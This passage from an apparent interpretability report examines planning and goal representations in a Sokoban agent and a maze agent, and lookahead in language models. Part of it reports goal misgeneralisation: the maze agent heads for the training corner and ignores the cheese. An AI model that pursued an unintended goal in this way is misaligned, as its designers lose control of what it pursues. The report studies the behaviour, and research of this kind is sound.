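Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and each of these forms a *channel*, a map of the board with one value per square. The three layers have 96 channels in all. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and found many that stand for movement in a particular direction, which they call *path channels*. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

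Suppose the agent plans to push a box right twice and then down twice. With 1 for an active cell, two channels together hold the route:

```
Board                     "Right"     "Down"
box    floor   floor      1  1  0     0  0  1
wall   wall    floor      0  0  0     0  0  1
wall   wall    target     0  0  0     0  0  0
```

The real channels are messier. Some signal a move with a negative value, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The researchers sorted all 96 into groups:

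| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Where boxes will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Where the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
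| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The path channels are the 59 channels in the first three groups. Short-term path channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones hold moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and the network then copies the later push into a short-term channel.

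### How a route grows

The network updates each square from its neighbours with small grids of weights called *kernels*. A simplified formula shows how the parts of the algorithm fit together. Let $R(x)$ be the value of the "right" channel for boxes at column $x$ of some row. Its next value is roughly

$$R'(x) = f\big(k\,R(x) + a\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) + c\,T(x) - w\,D(x) + s(x)\big)$$

where $f$ keeps the result within fixed limits and $k$ preserves part of the old value. The other terms do the following work.

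The plan starts with the term $s(x)$, which comes mainly from the picture of the board. Some kernels detect a box and activate "right" on squares to its right. Others detect a target and activate "right" on squares to its left, since a box there could reach the target by moving right. Short pieces of path therefore appear near both the box and the target before anything connects them.

The *plan extension kernels* lengthen these pieces one square at a time. The forward kernel ($a$) uses the fact that a box pushed right from one square arrives at the next, where it can be pushed right again. The backward kernel ($b$) works from the target towards the box, much as the tree-trained transformer works from its goal towards the root.

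$T(x)$ stands for contributions from the channels for other directions, which let a path turn a corner. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

On their own, the extension kernels would carry a path through walls and past targets. Negative contributions to $s(x)$ from the picture or the entity channels cancel the extension at walls, targets and squares next to boxes.

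*Pruning.* The kernels that spread positive values also spread negative ones. If a path runs into a wall and its last square becomes negative, the backward kernel lowers the square before it, then the one before that, until the whole path fades. The forward kernel can prune a path from its beginning in the same way.

$D(x)$ is the activation of rival directions at the same square. Each direction suppresses the others, so the network chooses the strongest one. This *winner-takes-all* mechanism operates among the short-term box channels but not the long-term ones, which may hold a different direction for later use.

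### A short level worked by hand

In this level, the agent must push a box from A1 to the target at C4, and there is a wall below row C. The drawing leaves out the squares to the left and above, where the agent stands to push.

```
      1       2       3       4
A     box     floor   floor   wall
B     floor   wall    wall    wall
C     floor   floor   floor   target
```

Applying the rule in idealized rounds gives these active squares:

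| Round | "Right" in row A | "Down" in column 1 | "Right" in row C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A1 | C3 |
| 2 | A1, A2 | A1, B1 | C2, C3 |
| 3 | A1, A2 (A3 turns negative) | A1, B1 (C1 turns negative) | C1, C2, C3 |
| 4 | A1 | A1, B1 | C1, C2, C3 |
| 5 | none | A1, B1 | C1, C2, C3 |

By round 3, both paths from the box have reached a wall. The path down column 1 survives because it has met the path growing backward from the target. A box pushed down from B1 arrives at C1, where "right" is already active, and the turning weights pass support from one channel to the other. The path along row A has no other path to turn onto, so the negative value at A3 spreads back to A2 and then weakens "right" at A1.

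Say "down" now stands at 0.8 at the box's square and "right" at 0.3. If each direction subtracts half of its rival's value, "down" falls to 0.65 and "right" to −0.1. The route that remains is down twice, then right three times. (The numbers are invented, and the real network does this with several channels per direction in all three layers at once.)

The agent must also work out its own steps. Other kernels copy the box's route into the agent-movement channels, shifted to the squares where the agent will stand. For example, "down" for a box at B1 becomes "down" for the agent at A1. The agent-movement channels' own extension kernels find the agent's path to the box. The next-action channels then extract the move at the agent's current square and pass it to the output network. This order supports Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the agent plans the boxes' routes before its own.

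### Testing the channels

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the contents of chosen channels with what those channels would have held if the network had started from a blank memory one step earlier. This removed anything the channels had carried for more than one step but still let them respond to the current board.

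Treating all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The number of channels explains only a small part of the difference, since treating a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The other channels still contribute something, and because the test concerns memory, it may miss whatever they recompute at every step.

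In another test, the researchers edited channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to. They tried this on 10,000 moves and counted a move as a success if the edit worked for at least one alternative action. This was the more lenient of the two success measures in the earlier study.

| What the researchers edited | Using channel labels | Using the earlier probes |
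|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% | – |
| Grid next action | 98.9% | – |
| Pooled next action | 99.7% | – |

The scores near 100% are the least informative, because the next-action channels sit just before the output and almost any network could have them, whether or not it plans. The box result shows that the labels indicate the plan at least as well as a trained probe does. The agent-movement score is lower than it would otherwise be because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included moves where it was.

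All these edits targeted the immediate action. They confirm that the path channels control behaviour, but the corridor experiment by Bush and colleagues is still better evidence that a change to a distant step alters an earlier one.

### Testing pruning and choice

To test pruning, the researchers found squares with negative values next to a planned path and made those values positive. If negative values erase a path, the neighbouring square should then keep its activation. It did in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also arise when directions compete and when the agent avoids pushes that would trap a box, and the test did not filter out those cases. The evidence for pruning is therefore good for the long-term channels and mixed for the short-term ones.

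In one level, this edit also changed the whole plan. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, show a path of three segments that ends at a wall. Normally the negative values travel back along this path. After the researchers removed them, the agent ignored the wall.

The researchers tested winner-takes-all on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were active at the first tick, but within the first few steps "down" had suppressed "right" because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The level was built to isolate these weights, so the test doesn't show how often such ties arise in ordinary play.

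### Scaling the weights for larger boards

The kernels explain why the agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. A path loses strength as it grows, and the network learned weights just large enough for its training boards, which were 10 by 10 including the border of walls. On a 40-by-40 board, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares, and further ticks could not extend it.

Taufeeque and colleagues took the kernels that update the agent's memory from its earlier memory and multiplied them by 1.2. In the simplified formula, this scales nearly everything except the signals from the picture. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of another level that requires backtracking. Before the change, it had solved that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

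A factor of 1.4 made things worse. The plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop, and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. A rough calculation suggests why only a narrow range of factors works. If a path keeps 85% of its strength at each square, it has 20% left after 10 squares and 4% after 20. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, which roughly preserves the path's strength. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, so any path, good or bad, grows until it reaches the activations' limits, and pruning then has to overcome a path at full strength.

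This is among the best evidence for the account, because the researchers used the account to diagnose a failure and repair it without retraining. But the edit scaled a large share of the network's weights, so the evidence isn't specific to one kernel. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which is a little surprising if those kernels are mainly responsible for building the plan.

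### Four more networks

A single network might have learned an unusual solution, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points. To avoid labelling hundreds of channels by hand, they used an automatic rule that labels a channel if it predicts some future movement almost perfectly. On the original network, the rule's labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones only moderately, with an F1 score of 73.7%.

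Each new network had between 28 and 36 planning channels under the rule, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short- and long-term channels and kernels that extend paths forward and backward. Most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The comparison didn't repeat the causal tests, but the similar weight structure makes it unlikely that the original network's solution was a one-off.

Saved copies of the original network show that the winner-takes-all weights appeared early. They stayed near zero for the first 10 million steps of training and had taken on their final pattern of signs by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through. Their size kept growing after that. The researchers describe the change as a sharp transition, but their measure exaggerates it. With $s$ for the average weight from a direction to itself and $c$ for the average weight to other directions, they calculate

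$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

which equals 1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, however small both are.

### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap in this account. Taufeeque and colleagues call them "not very useful" in the appendix but report in the main text that they sometimes matter, apparently on harder levels. They suspect the channels hold rules of thumb that influence which path the agent chooses.

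The labels for the 29 combined path channels are also loose. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was 66% for box channels and 51% for agent channels. For combined channels it was 48%, not much higher than the 40% for unlabelled ones. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, since a linear prediction from future moves can't capture routes that the network evaluates and then drops.

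Averaged over many channels, the kernels show a clean pattern of extension in one direction, which fits the account. Many of the individual kernels for pushing boxes down also match this pattern, but most don't. The network may spread one function over several untidy kernels, or some of these kernels may also do something else.

Several kinds of behaviour also remain unexplained:

- Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the two are at most 10 to 15 squares apart.
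- The agent sometimes starts pushing one box, switches to another to save steps, and then returns to the first.
- Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan wins even when it makes no difference to which plan is best.

The last of these suggests that the choice between routes depends partly on accidents of activation strength.

### Search or a spreading process

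Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network runs a form of bidirectional search. In their account, the extension kernels act as a transition model because they encode where a box will be after a push, and the strength of a path acts as its value, rising when the path connects to something useful and falling when it hits a wall. In their slides, they more cautiously call this "sort of a value function". They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimizes for a goal.

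Two results are good evidence for this reading. In the level with two equal routes, the network represents both and keeps one. In levels with dead ends, it drops a route because of where the route leads, before the agent has moved. These results partly revise the earlier study's tentative conclusion that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick one.

But the whole process is also a fixed local rule repeated at every square, like paint spreading through a maze from both ends and drying up in the dead ends. An earlier project in the same line of research, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, found almost the same process in a convolutional network trained on 9-by-9 mazes and run on a 33-by-33 one. The network's output suggested that positive "paint" spread from the start and goal, while negative paint spread from dead ends. This interpretation came from watching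 the output change, without any edits to the network, and each maze had only one route to find.

The choice between the readings depends on whether a path's strength reflects how good the path is. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the agent chose the longer route because that route reached the target with a higher activation. With three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the agent chose the shorter one. Normally both routes would start from nothing, and the shorter would connect first.

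So the network favors short routes without measuring their length, although its training reward included a penalty for every step. This doesn't rule out search, since breadth-first search, a standard method, also finds the shortest path by reaching the target along it first. But it does show that the network compares routes crudely, based on how early and strongly each one connects and whether it is blocked.

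This meets a weak form of this report's definition of search for the route of a single box, because the network generates more than one candidate and a competition affected by where each one leads removes all but one. The case is much weaker for the level as a whole. The kernels treat each box separately, and nothing in the account compares one complete assignment of boxes to targets with another. The account also doesn't explain how the agent in the corridor levels detects that one box would block the way to another, which is the best sign that it evaluates plans for more than open floor.

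A stronger test would offer two equally fast routes to the target, one of which strands a different box. If that route reliably ends up with weaker activations before the agent pushes anything, then activation strength carries information about a route's consequences as well as whether it is clear.

### Where the targets enter

The agent's goal enters the algorithm through kernels that detect target tiles. These kernels start the backward paths, and signals from the same tiles stop paths from running past them. The same extension kernels work for any arrangement of targets, so the mechanism is goal-parameterized to that extent.

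Information about the targets appears in several parts of the network, however. Every layer receives the picture of the board at every tick, so the network receives the target locations nine times per move. Eight entity channels also mark the targets, often mixed with boxes or the agent's position. One long-term path channel responds mainly to pushes that end on a target. Changing where the network represents a target would require accounting for all of these.

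Like the two probe studies, Taufeeque and colleagues report no edit that moves a target inside the network. The closest result, mentioned briefly in the appendix, is that ablating one entity channel changed 18 of 20 levels. That channel also marks boxes and the agent's future positions, so the result is weak evidence about targets.

The most obvious edit, adding a target to the output of the part of the network that first processes the picture, would be uninformative. That part is linear, so the edit is equivalent to drawing a target on the board, and the agent already handles targets in new places. A more useful experiment would move the target signal only where it reaches the path channels and leave the real target visible to the rest of the network. If the agent pushed the box to the new square and left it there, those signals would be enough to set the box's destination. If it hesitated,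 or pushed the box on to the real target, other channels must also hold part of the goal.

Even a successful edit would change only where boxes go. The goal of moving them to targets is built into the kernels that start paths at the targets. If the agent were instructed to keep boxes off the targets, the backward paths would have nowhere to start. Following an instruction to put a particular box on a particular target would require a way to tell the boxes apart, which the path channels don't appear to have.

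## Goal vectors in a maze-solving agent

The Sokoban experiments changed an agent's route but not its destination. Researchers have come closer to changing the destination of a simpler agent, a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. This network was a good subject because training had left it with two destinations, one of them unintended.

### Cheese in the corner

Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced it on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a maze game from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. The cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward.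 When they put the cheese in random places after training, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained agents on a less rigid version, with the cheese placed at random within a region at the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these agents, trained with the cheese always in the top right five-by-five squares. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

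The network receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze and has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. It can move the mouse in four directions or keep it still. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The game grid is 25 by 25 squares, and walls fill the space around smaller mazes.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

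When the cheese is outside the region where it appeared in training, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. To look for a pattern in this choice, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a *decision square*, the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239 runs.

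The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances did better, and greater distances made the agent less likely to choose the cheese:

| Distances that the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| All but cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| All but fork to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
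| All but fork to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance between the cheese and the corner is the most useful one. The agent is more likely to detour for cheese near where cheese appeared in training.

Mini and colleagues also infer from the effect of straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese that visual closeness itself attracts the agent. If the agent were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, the number of steps would matter instead, since a wall can make nearby cheese a long walk. The evidence for this inference is weaker, because the step count and straight-line distance from the fork correlate strongly (0.886), and dropping the straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the effect of straight-line distance disappeared in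 three and reversed in one, while the other two distances had the same effect in all 13.

These results show that the agent's choice depends on the maze and isn't random, but not how the network represents either destination. In some mazes, the agent stops at neither.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the picture. Mini and colleagues inspected all 128 and found 11 whose activity moves when the cheese moves. Channel 55, for example, has positive values at the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere.

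If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, their contents should be interchangeable between mazes with the cheese in the same place. The researchers tested this by replacing the contents of all 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

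A second version of the test averaged the change in move probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All the averages are small, probably because most squares lie in corridors, where there is little to decide. As expected, the cheese's location matters only for the cheese channels. But swapping those channels between mazes with the cheese in the same place had a larger effect than swapping random channels, when it should have had almost none. Mini and colleagues accept that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest they happened to select unusually influential channels. The channels seem to carry mainly the cheese's location, along with something else about the maze.

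### Drawing the agent to a chosen square

If the later layers read the cheese's location from these channels, writing a false location there should redirect the mouse. The simplest edit changes one activation out of 32,768:

1. Choose a target square and find the matching cell in channel 55. (Each cell covers about one and a half squares in each direction.)
2. Run the network on the real picture as far as the middle layer.
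3. Set that one cell to 5.5.
4. Let the remaining layers choose a move, then repeat for the next move.

In many mazes, the mouse walks to the chosen place and ignores the real cheese, but in others it ignores the edit and heads for the corner. The edit is also far stronger than the natural signal from real cheese, which is around 0.6 in this channel.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and made every free square the target in turn. They then calculated how likely the agent was to follow the direct route there. For a route of $t$ steps, where the agent gives the correct move at step $i$ a probability of $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, the score is

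$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

This score is a kind of average probability per step, and it's easy to mistake for a success rate. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.9 means a 35% chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.65 means about a 1% chance. The agent may still reach the target after a pause or a wrong turn, but the score doesn't count this.

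On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 across all squares. Editing all 11 channels, using a smaller value of 1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit.

Scores varied widely between squares. Editing seven of the channels gave a score of about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that route. High scores on the route are weak evidence that the edit works, because the unedited agent already tends to go that way. Better evidence is that the edit raised the average score at every distance from the route.

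Two things seem to limit the edits. First, the agent often ignores even real cheese that lies far from the corner, so a perfect imitation would fail there too. Second, real cheese still steers the agent better than the edits do, so the edits don't reproduce all of its effects on the network. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Part of the gap may instead arise because the edit is crude, putting one large spike where real cheese would produce a broader and weaker pattern.

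### Subtracting the cheese

Another edit removes the attraction of the cheese without anyone having to know which channels matter. Let $A(c, p)$ be all the activations at the middle layer when the cheese is present and the mouse is at position $p$, and $A(\varnothing, p)$ the same without the cheese. The researchers calculate a *cheese vector* once per maze, with the mouse at the start:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(c, \text{start}) - A(\varnothing, \text{start})$$

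They then subtract this fixed vector at every move, wherever the mouse has got to:

$$A'(c, p) = A(c, p) - v_{\text{cheese}}$$

At the start, the subtraction cancels exactly and leaves $A(\varnothing, \text{start})$, so the network behaves as if there were no cheese. Anywhere else, it is only an approximation. Here is the calculation for one maze, with three invented activations standing in for the full set:

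| | Cell near the cheese | Cell near the start | Cell near the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse at start, cheese present | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mouse at start, cheese removed | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheese vector | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse at fork, cheese present | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mouse at fork, cheese vector subtracted | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last row correctly shows the mouse's new position, because the vector is zero there. The cheese's effect on the activations is almost gone. If the first cell would have been −0.2 without cheese, 0.1 of that effect remains, because the mouse's move slightly changed the activation near the cheese.

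Across 100 mazes, the edit reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent usually headed for the corner instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese from the agent rather than weaken its desire for cheese. In several mazes, the agent moved almost exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the image, although in a few it moved differently. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more often. A stronger desire should have increased cheese-seeking, but a stronger signal that cheese is present may not affect an agent that already detects it.

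The network's convolutional layers help explain why a single vector works for the whole walk. Each activation halfway through the network depends on only part of the image, so cheese in the middle can affect at most 100 of the 256 cells in a channel, and cheese in a corner only 25. When the mouse is far from the cheese, the mouse's movements hardly change the cells that the cheese affects.

The same fact probably explains why a cheese vector works only for cheese near a particular location. A vector from one maze also worked in a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place. Judging by examples, it still worked when the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position, but not when it was further away. Two tiles are little more than one cell on the 16-by-16 map, so the old activation pattern still overlaps the new one. When the cheese is further away, subtracting the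 vector lowers activations where there is no cheese and leaves the signal from the actual cheese unchanged.

### A vector for the corner

The agent's other destination has a vector too. In a 2023 post, Turner, who supervised the project, built on a colleague's observation that the corner attracts the agent more when an open path runs all the way to the extreme top right of the maze. He took a maze $m$, opened such a path to make $m^{+}$, and compared the activations with the mouse at the start:

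$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m^{+}, \text{start}) - A(m, \text{start})$$

Mini and colleagues print the two mazes in the opposite order in their main text, but their appendix matches Turner's order. Adding this vector in the original maze made the agent more likely to go to the top right. In one maze, the unedited agent settled in a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector it went all the way up. Adding half the vector had a slight effect in that maze, while adding 20 times the vector pushed the agent down and left. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes.

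Subtracting the corner vector did almost nothing, and Turner could not explain why. A plausible reason is that the vector captures the effect of a corridor that the original maze doesn't have, so there is no such effect to subtract. Conversely, the cheese vector captures the effect of cheese that is already in the maze, so subtracting it changes the agent's behavior but adding it doesn't.

The corner vector also transfers between mazes. In one case, Turner took the vector from a tiny maze and added it in a large one, and the mouse walked competently to the middle. The extra walls around the tiny maze put its top right corner near the middle of the full image, so the vector seems to mark a position in the image rather than the idea of a corner.

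Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the edits to interfere with each other. The result is less surprising if each vector mostly changes the part of the map around its own location.

### Redundant, distributed and partly retargetable

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The three claims have different amounts of support.

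The evidence that the channels are redundant is fairly good. Eleven channels mark the cheese's location, and setting channel 55 to zero made the agent seek cheese only slightly less. But the channels aren't identical, because editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze, unlike editing channel 55. Removing the cheese signal from larger and larger groups of channels would show how many the agent needs.

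The retargeting scores imply that the representation is distributed, since editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was larger. Real cheese worked better still. Turner also checked the cheese vector in 14 other networks, each with a training region of a different size. It worked in nearly all of them, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one network. The exceptions were the network trained with the cheese in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and the one with a two-by-two training region, which rarely does.

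The edits only partly retarget the agent. During training, the cheese was always in the top right region, but the edits sometimes lead the agent to squares elsewhere. A switch between a few memorized destinations couldn't do this. However, the agent often fails to reach squares far from its usual route, and no edit removes its tendency to go to the corner.

The edits can also be interpreted in two ways. The agent may still have the goal of reaching the cheese but represent the cheese in the wrong place, or the edits may directly change a destination that the cheese normally sets. Both interpretations predict that the agent will walk to the chosen square. Under either interpretation, the edited variable can encode a location in the maze but not a different kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese. This limitation matters for the broader debate about retargeting.

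### An agent with several targets

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze test with simpler, fixed-size mazes to study training methods that might prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the goal object a fixed colour and shape and adds distractors that give no reward, so an agent can learn to pursue the wrong visual cue as well as the wrong place. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies steering to an agent's choice between two routes to the same goal, which is closer to the route edits in Sokoban.

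*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, is the follow-up most directly relevant to the cheese channels. It studies an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key to open locks and then takes a gem. The agent's network is a smaller variant of the cheese agent's, with five convolutional layers.

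This agent's later convolutional layers have no equivalent of the cheese channels. The same channels respond to all four objects at different strengths, and vectors made the same way as the cheese vector steered the agent much less well. A cruder edit, shifting every activation in the last convolutional layer by the same amount, worked better. In a maze with one object in each of four arms and no locks, the unedited agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation made it take the green key in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key in 52%.

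The thesis attributes this to how the activations change during a game. They are strongly negative in regions the agent hasn't visited yet, and rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations at once may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when blue is no longer the target. This doesn't explain why lowering them leads the agent to the red key, and it is hard to predict which intervention strength will produce a given target.

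Cheese channels may thus be a solution for agents with a single kind of target, but the comparison can't establish this because the two agents also differ in size and play different games. Most of the Heist results come from one saved copy of one network.

### Whether the agent plans its route

Finding where an agent stores its destination does not show how the agent gets there. After the edit, the mouse walks through corridors to the chosen square, so the network turns a location and the walls into moves. It could do this by looking ahead or through a process that does not represent later steps.

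The simplest rules don't explain the agent's behavior. A mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck, because each maze has only one route and many dead ends. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a network from the same set of maze agents in a maze where the mouse could go up or take the route to the left. It went left with 96% probability. Mini and colleagues show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer walk to the cheese in one, and the agent is far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. The network's choice at the fork therefore seems to depend on the route's layout as well as its direction.

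*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found channels in the network's last convolutional layer whose activity depends on the direction of the route to the cheese. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, which determines whether the mouse should go up or right to reach the cheese. Across rotated versions of the pair, the total activity in channel 121 was around 35 when the route led up and at most about 10 when it didn't. Another channel was similarly more active when the route led right.

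When the cheese is outside the region where it appeared in training, channel 121 is often active if the route to the *corner* leads up. The mouse then goes up in about 95% of cases and usually misses the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel therefore influences the agent's moves, but it represents only the next move, so like the Sokoban agent's next-action channels, it is not evidence of planning.

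Trim and Grayston considered whether the mouse follows a more elaborate plan, going to the corner first and then to the cheese. They placed the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. The mouse moved down with a probability of about 51% and left with a probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against such a plan, but it comes from only one maze.

None of these experiments found a representation of squares further along the route, and the network could work without one. An earlier convolutional network seemed to solve mazes by filling in dead ends. A similar process here would leave the correct exit open at each fork without representing any future moves. Retargeting is weak far from the usual route, which may mean that the network uses partly separate machinery to reach the corner. A simple limit on distance can't explain this weakness, since the agent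 regularly crosses large mazes to reach cheese near the corner.

The Heist agent is the best candidate for a stored route. Its negative regions follow the corridors it has yet to visit, and when the researchers set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, the agent always went to the fourth. Unlike the value of 5.5 in channel 55, zero is within the normal range of the activations. But the edit covered both the path along each arm and the object at its end, so the agent may just have no longer detected the three objects. Zeroing the activations along a corridor but not at the object beyond it would distinguish the two explanations.

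## Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token, but writing a rhyming line seems to require deciding early how the line will end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents evidence that the model represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote the first word of that second line. Earlier studies had read information about later text from models' activations, but most had not tested whether the models used it.

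### Reading later words from present activations

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the activations at a single token reveal about the tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the activations at "in" from one layer into a run on an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model still produced "York" after "New".

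With a prompt tuned for the purpose, the method predicted the correct token two places ahead in more than 48% of cases. A baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other reached 20.1%. The method worked best on activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer.

The 48% overstates how much the copied activations contain by themselves. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-J only where it had predicted the next token correctly, and the second run also received the tokens in between, such as "New". A linear probe reading only the activations was right about 25% of the time at a middle layer. Much of the success also came from text with an obvious continuation. Accuracy was 95% when the model's confidence was above 90%, and 26% when it was below 30%.

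Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked further ahead. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the whole response:

- how long it would be
- how many steps a solution to a maths problem would take
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning
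- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would agree with true statements and disagree with false ones

The probes did clearly better than chance, and they still worked on prompts from other datasets, though less well. They also predicted response length much better than the model did when the researchers asked it for an estimate.

These results could arise without planning. The models in this study always chose the most likely token, so the prompt determined the entire response. As with the toy agent that follows a memorized table, a probe could learn which prompts lead to which responses. For example, a maths problem with many quantities tends to need many steps. A classifier that reads the text of the prompt would be a better baseline than chance. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations influence the response.

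*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar experiment on paragraphs, Pochinkov's *ParaScopes* (2025). Pochinkov decoded the topic of a new paragraph from a model's activations just before the model started writing it. A topic is easier to anticipate than a particular word, since a text's subject and structure often indicate what comes next.

### Preparing for later words or helping with the next one

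*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons why activations can predict later text. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes for the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model writing about Paris may represent "France" to choose its next word, and that representation stays useful for the rest of the paragraph. A probe could then predict some later words even though the model hadn't prepared for them.

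Training can reward pre-caching even though the model predicts only one token at a time, because later positions draw on what the model computed at earlier ones. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

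The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve its prediction at position $j$. Wu and colleagues trained models without the $j > i$ terms, which they call *myopic* training. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching isn't needed for good performance on that task.

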